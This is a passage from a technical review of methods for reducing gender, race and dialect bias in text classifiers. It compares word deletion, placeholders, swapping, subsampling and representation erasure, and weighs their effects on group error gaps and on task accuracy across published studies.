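The study gives the true positive rate gap as a sum over the 28 occupations. The table divides it by 28.

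| Training set (2022, RoBERTa) | Compression score | Average gap, points | Average gap after retraining the last layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 86.1% |
| Words deleted | 1.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 85.1% |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 85.2% |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 86.1% |

Deletion more than halved the compression score but narrowed the average gap by only 16%. Subsampling did not significantly change the score, yet it narrowed the gap by a third. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32 with subsampling, but only to 0.70 with deletion.

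These results fit the surgeon example, but they weaken part of the critics' case. The subsampled model leaked more information about gender than the model trained on edited text, yet it treated men and women more equally.

Deletion did even worse when the researchers left RoBERTa as it was and trained only a final classification layer. Subsampling cut the average gap from 11.0 points to 5.8, while deletion left it at 11.3.

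Deletion does better in the fourth column of the table, which shows the results after the researchers froze each fine-tuned model and retrained only its last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The subsampled model's gap grew from 5.7 points to 7.7, while the gap after deletion stayed at about 7. Subsampling had trained the last layer not to use gender, but the rest of the model still encoded it, so a new last layer could use it again. This matters when a company takes a model that someone else has debiased and adapts it to a new task.

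Swapping passed a similar test on coreference resolution. Before any edit, RoBERTa scored 6.6 F1 points higher on sentences that matched a job's gender stereotype than on sentences that contradicted it. Adding swapped copies to the training text cut the difference to 2.3 points, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 3.7. Anonymising names did not help on its own. Swapping probably suits coreference because the model's task is to connect a pronoun with a profession, and swapping corrects that link. In occupation prediction, the model can use proxies instead.

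### Deleting the words that remain

The researchers tried deleting the proxies too, using the repeated deletion described earlier and removing the ten strongest words for each gender in every round.

The words that pointed to women included "husband", "women", "nurse", "children" and "families". Those that pointed to men included "chief", "computer", "software" and "security". As with De-Arteaga and colleagues' list, the first round of deletion had left in demographic words such as "husband" and "women". But "nurse" and "software" describe people's work, and an occupation classifier needs many words like these.

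The researchers then repeated the procedure on nurses alone to rule out differences between jobs. "Midwife", "book" and "joining" pointed to women, and "emergency", "forces" and "registered" to men. Someone listing gendered words is unlikely to think of "registered", and deleting it from "registered nurse" would remove useful evidence of the job. A longer list can therefore remove more useful information, but the study doesn't report how the gap or the accuracy changed after these extra rounds, so it's unclear how much the longer list would help. A short training run can also make editing look more effective than it is. BERT recovered most of its ability to predict gender from Minot and colleagues' edited notes after ten epochs.

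### Race in nurses' notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) stripped direct mentions of race from nurses' notes on about 58,000 patients at two hospitals by removing only six words, including "African-American" and "Caucasian". They also removed revealing place names from one hospital's notes. Their best models could still tell Black patients from white ones, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where guessing would give 0.5.

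Some of the clues to race had a medical explanation. "Sickle", from sickle cell anaemia, and "asthma" pointed to Black patients, who have these conditions more often. Others had no such explanation. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin, but they can't prove it from the notes.

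Descriptions of family life were another clue to a patient's race. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. For one Black patient, a model changed its prediction to white when the researchers added that the family was "loving and caring".

No word edit handles these clues well. Deleting "bruising" hides an injury, and the word has no counterpart to swap in. When Adam and colleagues removed only the common skin-related words from the Boston notes, the AUC fell to 0.76. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race instead lowered it to 0.73, which is still well above chance.

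Other medical data also reveal race. In *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* (2024), a model that used only sleep-related keywords from children's notes predicted race or ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which editing text would not change.

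To see whether this could harm patients, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults. They randomly assigned half of each group an imaginary condition that called for treatment, then labeled a larger share of the eligible white patients than of the Black ones as treated. They trained a simple classifier to recommend treatment based on the edited notes and whether the patient had the condition. When the treatment gap in the training data was 10 points, the gap in the classifier's recommendations was about 3 points. When the training gap was 30 points, the recommendation gap was nearly 10.

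So about a third of the bias got through even though the text contained no racial terms. Adam and colleagues did not run the simulation on unedited notes, so it is unclear how much the edit helped. The imaginary treatment also depended only on the condition and race, so race was the only useful thing the classifier could learn from the notes. Real notes also contain medical reasons for treatment.

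### Dialect and mistaken labels

Dialect is even harder to capture in a word list, because it shows in spelling and grammar as well as vocabulary. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained a large version of RoBERTa on 86,000 tweets that people had labelled as toxic or not. They then ran it on 12,000 other tweets by people who had stated their race. The model flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American users as toxic and 7.2% of those by white users. The researchers assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

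The researchers tested methods that might catch bias a word list misses, but did not test word edits. One method trained the classifier alongside a second model that saw only the dialect, to discourage the classifier from relying on dialect. Others kept only a third of the training tweets, chosen to limit the easy shortcuts the classifier could learn.

| Method (2021, RoBERTa-large) | Gap in tweets flagged, points |
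|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| Training against a dialect-only model | 5.1 |
| Keeping a random third of the tweets | 5.0 |
| Keeping the hardest third | 5.3 |
| Filtering out easily predicted tweets | 4.3 |
| Correcting suspect labels | 3.7 |

Most of the methods did no better than discarding two thirds of the tweets at random. Keeping only the hardest third of the tweets reduced the correlation between African American English and the "toxic" label in the training data from 0.41 to 0.29, but the gap between Black and white users barely changed.

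Changing the labels helped most. Zhou and colleagues took tweets in African American English that were labelled toxic and used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite them in English more typical of white users. If a classifier judged the new version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed 954 labels, or 12% of the toxic labels on tweets in that dialect. The researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them. They warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little African American English.

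Even so, the experiment shows that deletion, placeholders and swapping cannot correct wrong labels. If the people who labelled the tweets mistook a friendly greeting for abuse, editing the words leaves that mistake in place. Subsampling would not correct it either.

### Removing the trait from the model's representation

If information about gender or race is spread over the whole text, it may be easier to remove after the model has combined it. A neural network turns a text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and then predicts the label from those numbers. Erasure methods try to remove that information from the numbers.

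Elazar and Goldberg tested an early approach, adversarial training. An encoder h turns a tweet x into numbers, a classifier c uses them to predict the label y, and an adversary uses them to predict the author's group z. The adversary learns to guess better while the encoder and the classifier learn to minimise

$$L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(\text{adv}(h(x)), z)$$

L is the penalty for wrong predictions, so the encoder's objective improves when the classifier is right and the adversary is wrong. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the group.

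A new classifier could recover the writer's race 64.5% of the time from a model trained only to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, even though the training data was perfectly balanced. Adversarial training lowered this to 56.0%, but the figure was 59.7% on tweets not used in training. Using five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the model could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words are partly responsible, because they appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to remove the information they carry about race.

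Later methods calculate which parts of the representation to remove. Jourdan and colleagues found that two of them, RLACE and LEACE, hid gender from linear classifiers but not from a small neural network. Their own method splits the representation into 20 components and deletes those that matter most for gender and least for occupation. It balanced hiding gender and predicting occupation better than neutralising the words did. However, some components contain information about both, so the two can't always be separated cleanly.

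#### Erasure without protected labels

Most erasure methods share a drawback with subsampling: somebody has to know each person's group. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use what people write about themselves instead. Their classifier predicts whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is helpful. A language model turns each question and answer into numbers x, and the author's profile text into numbers h. The method then computes

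$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat{x} = (I - U_k U_k^{\top})\,x$$

Ω measures how x and h vary together, and the columns of U are the k directions in x that vary most closely with the profiles. The second formula removes those directions from x. If x had only two numbers and only the first varied with the profiles, the method would set the first to zero and keep the second.

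Shao and colleagues removed 50 directions and averaged the results across BERT, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. On Stack Overflow, the gap in true positive rate between authors from different countries fell from 11.5 points to 2.0, while accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. A version that used the country labels reduced the gap to 3.4 points and left accuracy at 66.8%, but it removed fewer directions, so the comparison is uneven. Removing 50 random directions hardly changed the gap.

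The method was less reliable elsewhere. On a site about the English language, the gap between countries fell only from 10.1 points to 9.4. The gender gap shrank slightly on three sites and grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points on Stack Overflow. The gender results are weak evidence either way, because the classifiers were only 54% to 59% accurate even before erasure, and guessing would give about 50%.

#### Removing the stereotype and keeping the recognition

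Erasing a trait can do harm, because a model's tasks sometimes depend on it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, without damaging its ability to recognise which names are typical of which groups. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and switched off up to 100 features in each layer.

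Researchers asked the model to assign a gender or race to 41 professions and measured how far its answers were from an even split. Switching off the features that most influenced its answers about names reduced gender bias by 6.1% and race bias by 34.2%. Name recognition improved by 0.8% for gender and worsened by 2.1% for race. The effect on race bias varied by job, with less bias for engineers and more for janitors.

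The same technique increased bias by 75.5% when the model had to match professions with levels of education, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Choosing features by how closely they tracked each category, rather than by their influence on the answer, lowered the education bias by 30.7%.

Many of the influential features responded to formal or technical language rather than to words about race or gender. Shan and Mueller conclude that keyword-based methods will not reliably remove bias. This is reasonable, but they did not test a word edit, and assigning a race to "engineer" is a somewhat different task from judging a biography.

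### What a word list still offers

The case for word edits is partly practical. Erasure needs access to a model's internal numbers, and Shan and Mueller also needed autoencoders that other researchers had built for Gemma. A company that rents a closed model over the internet has neither, but can still edit the text it sends.

Word lists are also easier to inspect than the method of Jourdan and colleagues, who can only partly explain what it removes. In one version, the most gendered component clearly corresponded to words such as "she" and "his", but they could not interpret the components produced by the version that hid gender best.

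A reviewer can see what the script deleted, but not what the remaining words reveal. Adam and colleagues asked 42 doctors to guess patients' race from ten edited notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time, and in about three quarters of their answers they said they were purely guessing. This is limited evidence of a gap between people and machines, because the researchers had picked four notes that their model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have scored only about 50% on them. But it does suggest that a doctor who finds no trace of race in edited notes can't guarantee that the notes don't reveal it.

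A developer can check whether the edited text still reveals the group by training a classifier to predict it, and can compare the final model's errors across groups. The developer can also combine word edits with subsampling, since neither requires access to the model's internals. In a dataset like Bias in Bios, a script can record each person's gender from the pronouns, balance the genders within each occupation, and then delete the gendered words. The 2022 study tested deletion and subsampling separately, so it doesn't show whether combining them reduces bias more than either does alone.

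## Which edit makes classifiers treat groups more equally

Deleting gendered words and adding gender-swapped copies make a classifier's errors more equal by about the same amount, according to the most direct comparison so far, from 2023. Few other studies have tested more than one remedy on the same task and compared the errors across groups. Some of these found that editing the fine-tuning text achieves little when the model is already pretrained.

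### Deletion and swapping side by side

Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and ALBERT-large, a more compact version of BERT, on three versions of the text: the original, one with the gendered words deleted, and one with gender-swapped copies added. One task was to predict occupations in Bias in Bios, limited to the seven with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. The other was to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, where raters had recorded the gender of the people each comment was about.

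The researchers considered De-Arteaga and colleagues' list of names and pronouns too short, so they deleted the words on a much longer list of gendered terms, along with the first names that Hall Maudslay and colleagues collected. The swaps also covered names, and each swapped copy kept the label of its original. The table shows the gap between men and women in percentage points, averaged over ten splits of the data into training and test sets.

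| Task and measure (2023) | Model | Original text | Words deleted | Swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, true positive rate | BERT | 13.5 ± 3 | 12.5 ± 2 | 12.2 ± 2 |
| Biographies, true positive rate | ALBERT | 13.8 ± 2 | 12.7 ± 1 | 12.1 ± 2 |
| Comments, true positive rate | BERT | 4.4 ± 2 | 2.6 ± 2 | 2.7 ± 1 |
| Comments, true positive rate | ALBERT | 7.7 ± 4 | 3.2 ± 2 | 3.7 ± 2 |
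| Comments, false positive rate | BERT | 11.8 ± 4 | 7.6 ± 3 | 6.5 ± 2 |
| Comments, false positive rate | ALBERT | 11.5 ± 4 | 2.5 ± 2 | 2.9 ± 1 |

The gaps under deletion and swapping never differ by more than 1.1 points, and the error margins are 1 to 3 points. Deletion has the smaller gap in three rows and swapping in the other three. If each margin is a standard deviation over the ten splits, the uncertainty in each average is only about a third of the margin, but the results would still be too close to tell which edit works better.

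Whether either edit works seems to depend on the task. On biographies, the edits narrowed the gap by only 1.0 to 1.7 points, which is within the error margins, although Tokpo and colleagues call the improvement significant. The evidence is more convincing on comments, where the gap in false alarms fell by 4 to 9 points.

The figure for ALBERT after deletion may overstate how equally the classifier treats men and women. Its accuracy on comments about women was 79%, with a margin of 14 points, so some of the training runs probably failed. A failed classifier that gives every comment the same label would score well on equality because it makes no distinction between men and women.

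The researchers also tested the classifiers on texts with the gendered words swapped, and the results help to explain why the edits helped more on comments. For the BERT classifier trained on the original text, the swap reduced the true positive rate gap on biographies only from 13.5 points to 11.6, but it reduced the false positive rate gap on comments from 11.8 points to 2.9. This suggests the classifier was reacting strongly to the gendered words in comments, but mostly to the rest of the text in biographies, which neither edit changes.

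The counterfactual gap, shown here in percentage points, gives a different ranking.

| Task (2023) | Model | Original text | Words deleted | Swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | BERT | 5.1 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Biographies | ALBERT | 6.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Comments | BERT | 11.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Comments | ALBERT | 14.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Swapping is clearly better than deletion here, since the error margins for both edits are at most 1 point and usually round to zero. However, the figures for deletion show that the test texts still contained gendered words, and deleting those too would have brought the gap to zero. Swapping therefore has an advantage for a developer who can't edit incoming text, but not for one who can run the same deletion script on everything.

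### Deletion and debiased word embeddings

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) found that deleting gendered words narrowed the true positive rate gap about as much as a strong method of removing gender from word embeddings. A milder method, which removed only part of the gender information, widened the gap.

Both methods start by finding a "gender direction", the main way in which the embeddings of pairs such as "he" and "she" differ. The milder method removes the component along this direction from supposedly neutral words, such as "nurse", but keeps it in gendered words. The stronger method removes it from every word and also gives both words in a pair the same embedding, so the classifier receives the same input for "he" and "she".

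About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their gender components are noisy. Averages of the component over whole biographies overlapped heavily between men and women because this noise obscured the signal from "he" and "she". The milder method removed the noise and made the signal clearer.

Leakage from the occupation classifier's internal representation confirmed this. It was 86% with ordinary embeddings, 88% with the milder method, 68% after deletion and 66% with the stronger method.

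The study also tested the two halves of the stronger method separately. Removing the gender direction alone raised the gap from 9.1 points to 10.3, while merging the pairs alone lowered it to 8.0.

Merging pairs is close to using typed placeholders, because "he" and "she" become one symbol and "husband" and "wife" become another. The researchers merged the same words they deleted in the other experiment, so this is a rare comparison of deletion and something like a placeholder on the same word list. Deletion left a gap of 7.0 points and merging left 8.0, but without error margins, a one-point difference is weak evidence. However, a merged embedding keeps the average meaning of the two words, whereas a new placeholder token would have to learn its meaning from the training text.

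### Placeholders and swaps as extra training examples

In 2022, Wadhwa and colleagues used three edits: replacing one identity word with another, replacing identity words with a placeholder, and swapping both members of a pair. But they added the edited copies to the original comments rather than replacing the originals, which makes a large difference for placeholders.

Suppose 60 of 100 comments containing "gay" are toxic, as are 10 of 100 comments containing "straight" (these numbers are invented). The table shows what share of the comments with each word would be toxic.

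| Training text | "gay" | "straight" | [IDENTITY] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | none |
| Placeholder put in place of both words | none | none | 35% |
| Copies with the placeholder added | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Swapped copies added | 35% | 35% | none |

Adding copies of comments with the demographic words replaced by placeholders leaves the original association between those words and the labels intact. The copies can still help a little by showing the classifier that the rest of a comment is often enough to judge it. Adding copies with the demographic words swapped evens out the association directly.

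Wadhwa and colleagues pooled the three kinds of copies in one training set, so their results for added copies don't show which edit helped. They also tried Garg and colleagues' loss term, which penalises a classifier for scoring a comment and its edited copy differently. In those tests they separated the edits, using copies with a different identity word, copies with a placeholder, or both.

The researchers trained convolutional networks on about 160,000 comments labelled for toxicity and on 1,914 posts from a white supremacist forum labelled for hate speech. They tested their original ten pairs of identity words and the longer list built from word embeddings. The table gives the counterfactual gap in percentage points.

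| Method (2022, convolutional network) | Toxic comments | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 6.71 |
| Edited copies added, ten pairs | 0.86 | 5.73 |
| Edited copies added, longer list | 0.45 | 3.10 |
| Loss term, other identity words | 0.16 | 1.77 |
| Loss term, placeholder | 0.21 | 2.03 |
| Loss term, both | 0.08 | 1.23 |
| Placeholder in place of the words | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The longer list helped more than the choice of edit did. With only ten pairs, the added copies did not make the toxicity classifier treat groups more equally, though this is partly because the test used the longer list. That list also contained loosely matched pairs, such as "Korea" with "Europe", so part of the measured gap has little to do with discrimination.

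In the loss term, other identity words worked slightly better than the placeholder. The difference is too small to show which works better in general, especially on the forum, where the test set had only 478 posts. The measure also favours identity words, because it is based on the same kind of replacement that the loss term trained the classifier to ignore.

Garg and colleagues compared errors across real groups of comments in 2018. They found that replacing demographic words with a placeholder evened out false alarms more than adding examples did, but made the detection of real abuse less equal. Wadhwa and colleagues did not make this comparison.

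### Whether pretraining undoes the edit

If pretraining taught a model that "gay" is an insult, deleting "gay" from the fine-tuning comments might leave the lesson in place.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, compared the ordinary RoBERTa-base model with a version that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. They fine-tuned both on Wikipedia comments and measured false alarms for 50 identity terms. They describe removing whole comments that mentioned a term, either all of them or only the toxic ones, which is more drastic than deleting words.

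The pretrained model's pattern of bias across the terms hardly changed. Its correlation with the original pattern was 0.99 after Steed and colleagues dropped the toxic comments and 0.93 after they dropped all of them. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to about zero. The pretrained model even labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that it learned this from how people use the word on the web.

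The correlation shows that the same terms remained the worst affected, but it doesn't measure how large the biases were. The model without pretraining was poor, with an accuracy of 67.4% on the original comments compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one. An edit that seems to remove the bias of such a weak classifier may not do the same for a useful one.

Biographies gave the opposite result. Steed and colleagues used the version of Bias in Bios that has no pronouns, and the model without pretraining still treated men and women unequally in much the same occupations as the pretrained one (a correlation of 0.93). Without pretraining, the model must have learned those associations from the words left in the biographies.

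They also balanced the number of men and women in each occupation and reported that this had little effect. That conflicts with the other 2022 experiment on RoBERTa, in which subsampling cut the average gap by a third.

#### Masking the identity words and their neighbours

*Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) followed up on this result. Its "scrubbing" replaces each identity word with BERT's [MASK] token, so the paper tests masking, although people often cite it as evidence against deletion.

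The researchers suspected that pretraining ties identity words to their proxies. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it learns to predict "she" from "husband" and "husband" from "she". If the fine-tuning text hides "she" but leaves "husband", a pretrained model can still infer the hidden word.

Their remedy also masks words that often appear together with an identity word. They score each pair of words x and y with normalised pointwise mutual information:

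$$\text{nPMI}(x; y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

Here p(x) is the share of texts that contain x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 1 if the two words always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never occur together. Suppose "she" appears in 50% of biographies, "dance" in 10%, and both in 8%. If the words were independent, both would appear in 5%, so the score is log(0.08/0.05) divided by −log(0.08), or about 0.19. The method masks every word that scores at or above a threshold with at least one identity word.

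The table compares this method with masking the identity words alone and with masking 30% of all words at random. The template sentences are artificial, like those in the earlier toxicity tests. The spread is the standard deviation across the 50 identity terms.

| Masked words (2022, BERT-base) | Biographies: root mean square gap | Templates: false positive rate | Templates: spread | Real comments: false positive rate |
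|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 7.3 | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Identity words | 10.3 | 7.7 | 24.2 | 3.4 |
| Random 30% | 11.0 | 7.7 | 23.8 | 4.9 |
| Identity words and proxies | 8.8 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 1.7 |

In toxic comment classification, masking only the identity words barely reduced bias. Before any masking, the classifier flagged virtually every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic. Also masking words that act as proxies for identity cut the rate for "gay" to either 38% or about 18%, as the paper gives different figures in two places.

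The test sentences must have kept their identity words, as in the 2023 experiment, because otherwise the spread would have been zero. The result shows that a pretrained classifier can be biased against the word "gay" even if the word never appears in its fine-tuning data, but not how the classifier would behave if a script also masked identity words in new comments.

The placeholder appears to do better in the biography column, but the result is hard to interpret. Masking words at random did nearly as well as masking the pronouns, so much of the improvement may have come from making the text less informative in general. Also, according to the paper, underscores had already replaced the names and pronouns in its biographies. If that applies to the first row, the pronoun mask had nothing left to cover, and the drop from 14.5 to 10.3 needs another explanation.

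#### Seventy-five more words

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) used BERT-base to repeat the experiments of Steed and colleagues. As in the original experiments, removing comments that mentioned an identity term helped only when the model had no pretraining. Balancing the genders in the biographies made little difference.

They then deleted more than the standard pronouns. They searched BERT's embeddings for common words close to "he" and "she", checked by hand that these were related to gender, and deleted the top 75. In the pretrained model, the bias shrank in every occupation. Choosing the words by their position along a gender direction gave similar results.

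Baksi and colleagues show these changes only in charts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the experiment shows that deletion can still help when a model is pretrained.

### Why the results disagree

Put next to each other, the four studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

| Study | Pretrained model | Edit to the fine-tuning text | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokpo and colleagues (2023) | BERT-large, ALBERT-large | Long list of gendered words and names deleted | Slightly smaller gaps on biographies, much smaller on comments |
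| Steed and colleagues (2022) | RoBERTa-base | Whole comments dropped if they mention an identity | Same identities remain worst affected |
| Panda and colleagues (2022) | BERT-base | Pronouns or 50 identity terms masked | Smaller gap on biographies, no change on comments |
| Baksi and colleagues (2024) | BERT-base | 75 gendered words deleted in addition to pronouns | Smaller bias in every occupation |

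The results conflict most on toxic comments, where Tokpo and colleagues found a large benefit and the two 2022 studies found almost none. The main reason is probably that they studied different groups. Tokpo and colleagues' 2023 experiment compared comments about men with comments about women. Steed and colleagues and Panda and colleagues covered 50 terms for religion, race, sexuality and other traits, and their worst results came from "gay" and "homosexual", which people often use as insults online. A pretrained model has probably already learned stronger associations for those words than for "woman".

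The choice of comments also matters because Tokpo and colleagues left out borderline ones, where an identity word can most easily influence a classifier's decision. They kept only comments that raters had clearly marked as toxic or that had a toxicity score of exactly zero.

The measures also differ in what they can detect. Tokpo and colleagues report the size of a gap, which can show that a bias has shrunk even if its direction hasn't changed. Steed and colleagues rely largely on correlations, which can't show this. They do estimate that a 10% decrease in mentions goes with a 7.2% decrease in false alarms for the pretrained model, but this estimate comes from a regression across identity terms, so it may reflect differences between the terms rather than the effect of dropping comments.

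On biographies, the word lists explain more of the difference in results. The two 2022 studies used the short standard list, while the 2023 and 2024 studies used longer ones. Even so, the 2023 list narrowed the gap by only about a point. The 2024 study found a reduction in every occupation, but those reductions could be just as small.

Tokpo and colleagues also tried changing the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. A BERT model pretrained on text with swapped copies had a gap of 13.2 points on biographies, barely below the ordinary model's 13.5. Adding swapped copies to the fine-tuning text as well reduced the gap to 11.6, compared with 12.2 when they were added only to the fine-tuning text. Tokpo and colleagues recommend doing both, but the 0.6-point difference is well within the margins of error.

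All of these models learned their task through fine-tuning. Developers now often give a general model written instructions instead, which leaves no fine-tuning text to edit. In 2024, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* tested models such as Mistral and reported that biases from pretraining matter more in this setting.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

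None of the comparisons from 2025 and 2026 tests deletion, placeholders and swapping on the same words in the same training text. Minot and colleagues called for this experiment in 2021, but it has still not been done. Newer studies mostly compare one edit with a more elaborate method.

In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), swapping pronouns narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women more than using examples written by a language model did. A classifier trained on the original text was right 98.6% of the time for men and 91.3% for women, a gap of 7.3 points. The pronoun-swapped copies described earlier cut the gap to 0.7 points. With the language model's more varied examples, the classifier was right 100% of the time for women and 98.1% for men, a gap of 1.9 points in women's favor. This classifier made fewer mistakes overall than the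 one trained with swapped pronouns, so a developer would have to decide whether equality or accuracy matters more.

Fayyazi and colleagues come closest to comparing masking with swapping in a large language model. They tested Llama 2 (2023) on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotypes. Its rate of biased answers was 28% without any remedy, 20% after training with swapped examples, 21% with identities substituted while the model was in use, and 13% with their own method. Their method combines masking with the blending and filtering described earlier, so masking alone may not explain the lower rate. The comparison did not include deletion.

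The researchers also tested Llama 2 on Bias in Bios. Having a language model rewrite each prompt in neutral terms lowered a measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.28, and the blending method lowered it to 0.11. They argue that a neutral rewrite makes the prompt neutral but does not control what the model then writes.

Two other studies from 2026 leave the training text unchanged. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compares removing names from Japanese résumés with instructing the model to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

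*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removes gender from the internal representations of Llama and other models on the Bias in Bios dataset. When a classifier could still predict gender with 63% accuracy, occupation accuracy was about 81%, compared with 66% to 74% for an earlier erasure method. The test measures how much gender information remains, not how equally the classifier treats men and women.

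## What each edit costs in task accuracy

In the bias experiments described so far, word edits usually reduced accuracy only slightly, whether the task was to predict occupations, toxicity or diagnoses. But few of these studies compared several edits on the same test. The fullest comparisons come from privacy research, because hospitals and companies have to hide names, places and dates before they share text, and they want to know which replacement leaves the text most useful for training.

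These results apply only partly to demographic words. Privacy scripts edit first names, as bias-reduction methods do, but normally leave "she" and "husband" unchanged. *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization* (Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) overlaps more with bias reduction because it also replaces indirect clues to identity, such as nationality. The identifiers that privacy scripts remove can also be rare. They made up an estimated 1.57% of the tokens in the Swedish patient records used in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2022).

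The two fields also judge a loss of accuracy differently. Privacy researchers see any loss as a drawback, but in bias research a small loss can be expected. A biography classifier gets part of its accuracy from the link between "she" and nursing. If the test data has the same link, an edit that stops the classifier from using gender should lower its accuracy slightly.

### Five replacements on six datasets

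In 2020, Adelani and colleagues edited training text in five ways, fine-tuned BERT on each version, and tested it on unedited text.

| Edit | What "Frankfurt Airport" becomes |
|---|---|
| Generic placeholder | The same non-word as every other sensitive term |
| Typed placeholder | LOC |
| Fixed example | "London", like every other place |
| Word-by-word swap | A random place word for each word, such as "New Francisco" |
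| Whole-entity swap | A random place, such as "New York" |

They did not test deletion, because it leaves no sign that anything is missing and can reverse a sentence's meaning. In their example, a patient who takes no medication "besides warfarin" becomes one who takes none.

The six datasets are mostly short requests and conversations. In VerbMobil, a collection of phone calls to arrange business meetings, the model had to mark every person, organisation, place, date and time (named-entity recognition). In three sets of questions and commands, it had to identify what the user wanted, such as a weather forecast. In restaurant and taxi bookings, it had to label the function of each utterance.

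The table shows F1 for VerbMobil and accuracy for the rest, averaged over ten runs. The sensitive words came from annotations, so detector errors could not affect the results.

| Training text (2020, BERT) | VerbMobil | ATIS (flights) | SNIPS (voice commands) | Facebook (alarms, weather) | Restaurants | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 78.9 | 90.0 |
| Generic placeholder | 0.2 | 94.8 | 89.7 | 97.4 | 75.9 | 88.1 |
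| Typed placeholder | 0.0 | 95.7 | 54.1 | 97.2 | 76.5 | 87.9 |
| Fixed example | 13.5 | 95.9 | 76.2 | 98.2 | 77.3 | 89.3 |
| Word-by-word swap | 72.6 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 78.4 | 89.9 |
| Whole-entity swap | 85.9 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 78.5 | 89.9 |

On every dataset except VerbMobil, neither kind of random swap lowered accuracy by more than 0.6 points. Generic and typed placeholders lowered it by between 1.9 and 3.6 points on four of the datasets and by much more on SNIPS.

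On VerbMobil, the model has to find the sensitive words themselves, so training it on placeholders teaches it to find placeholders, which don't appear in the test text. Swapping whole entities helped most with organisations, dates and times, which often consist of several words.

Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, found the same pattern with a small model for detecting personal information in forms such as invoices and payslips. F1 was 0.960 after training on the original text, 0.000 with placeholders and 0.656 with random fake values. These drops are weak evidence about occupation or toxicity classifiers, which don't have to find the demographic words.

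The SNIPS result is more relevant, because there the model has to label a whole sentence. Surprisingly, typed placeholders did far worse than generic ones, even though they carry more information. Adelani and colleagues don't explain this, but the extra information may be the cause. SNIPS has 39 types of sensitive term and only seven intents, so some types probably occur with just one intent. For example, the invented command "Add Adele to my running playlist" could become "Add [ARTIST] to my [PLAYLIST] playlist". A model could learn that [PLAYLIST] always means the user wants to add a song, and pay little attention to the other words. It would then do worse on ordinary commands, which don't contain that placeholder.

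Replacing a demographic word with a placeholder that names its category would reduce accuracy similarly only if the placeholder predicted the label. [RELIGION] might do so in hateful comments, but [PRONOUN] would not in biographies.

### Training on edited text and testing on unedited text

The mismatch between edited training text and unedited test text probably causes most of the accuracy loss from placeholders. Adelani and colleagues blame it for the collapse on VerbMobil, and another of their results supports this. When they left 10% of the sensitive words unedited, F1 rose by only about 4 points with word-by-word swaps but by around 60 with the generic placeholder, because a few real names were enough to teach the model what names look like.

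A developer who also edited the test text might therefore get a different ranking. On SNIPS, [PLAYLIST] would then appear in the test commands and could reveal the right answer, so typed placeholders might beat generic ones or even the original text. On VerbMobil, a model could score almost perfectly by marking every placeholder, but it would be useless for finding real names.

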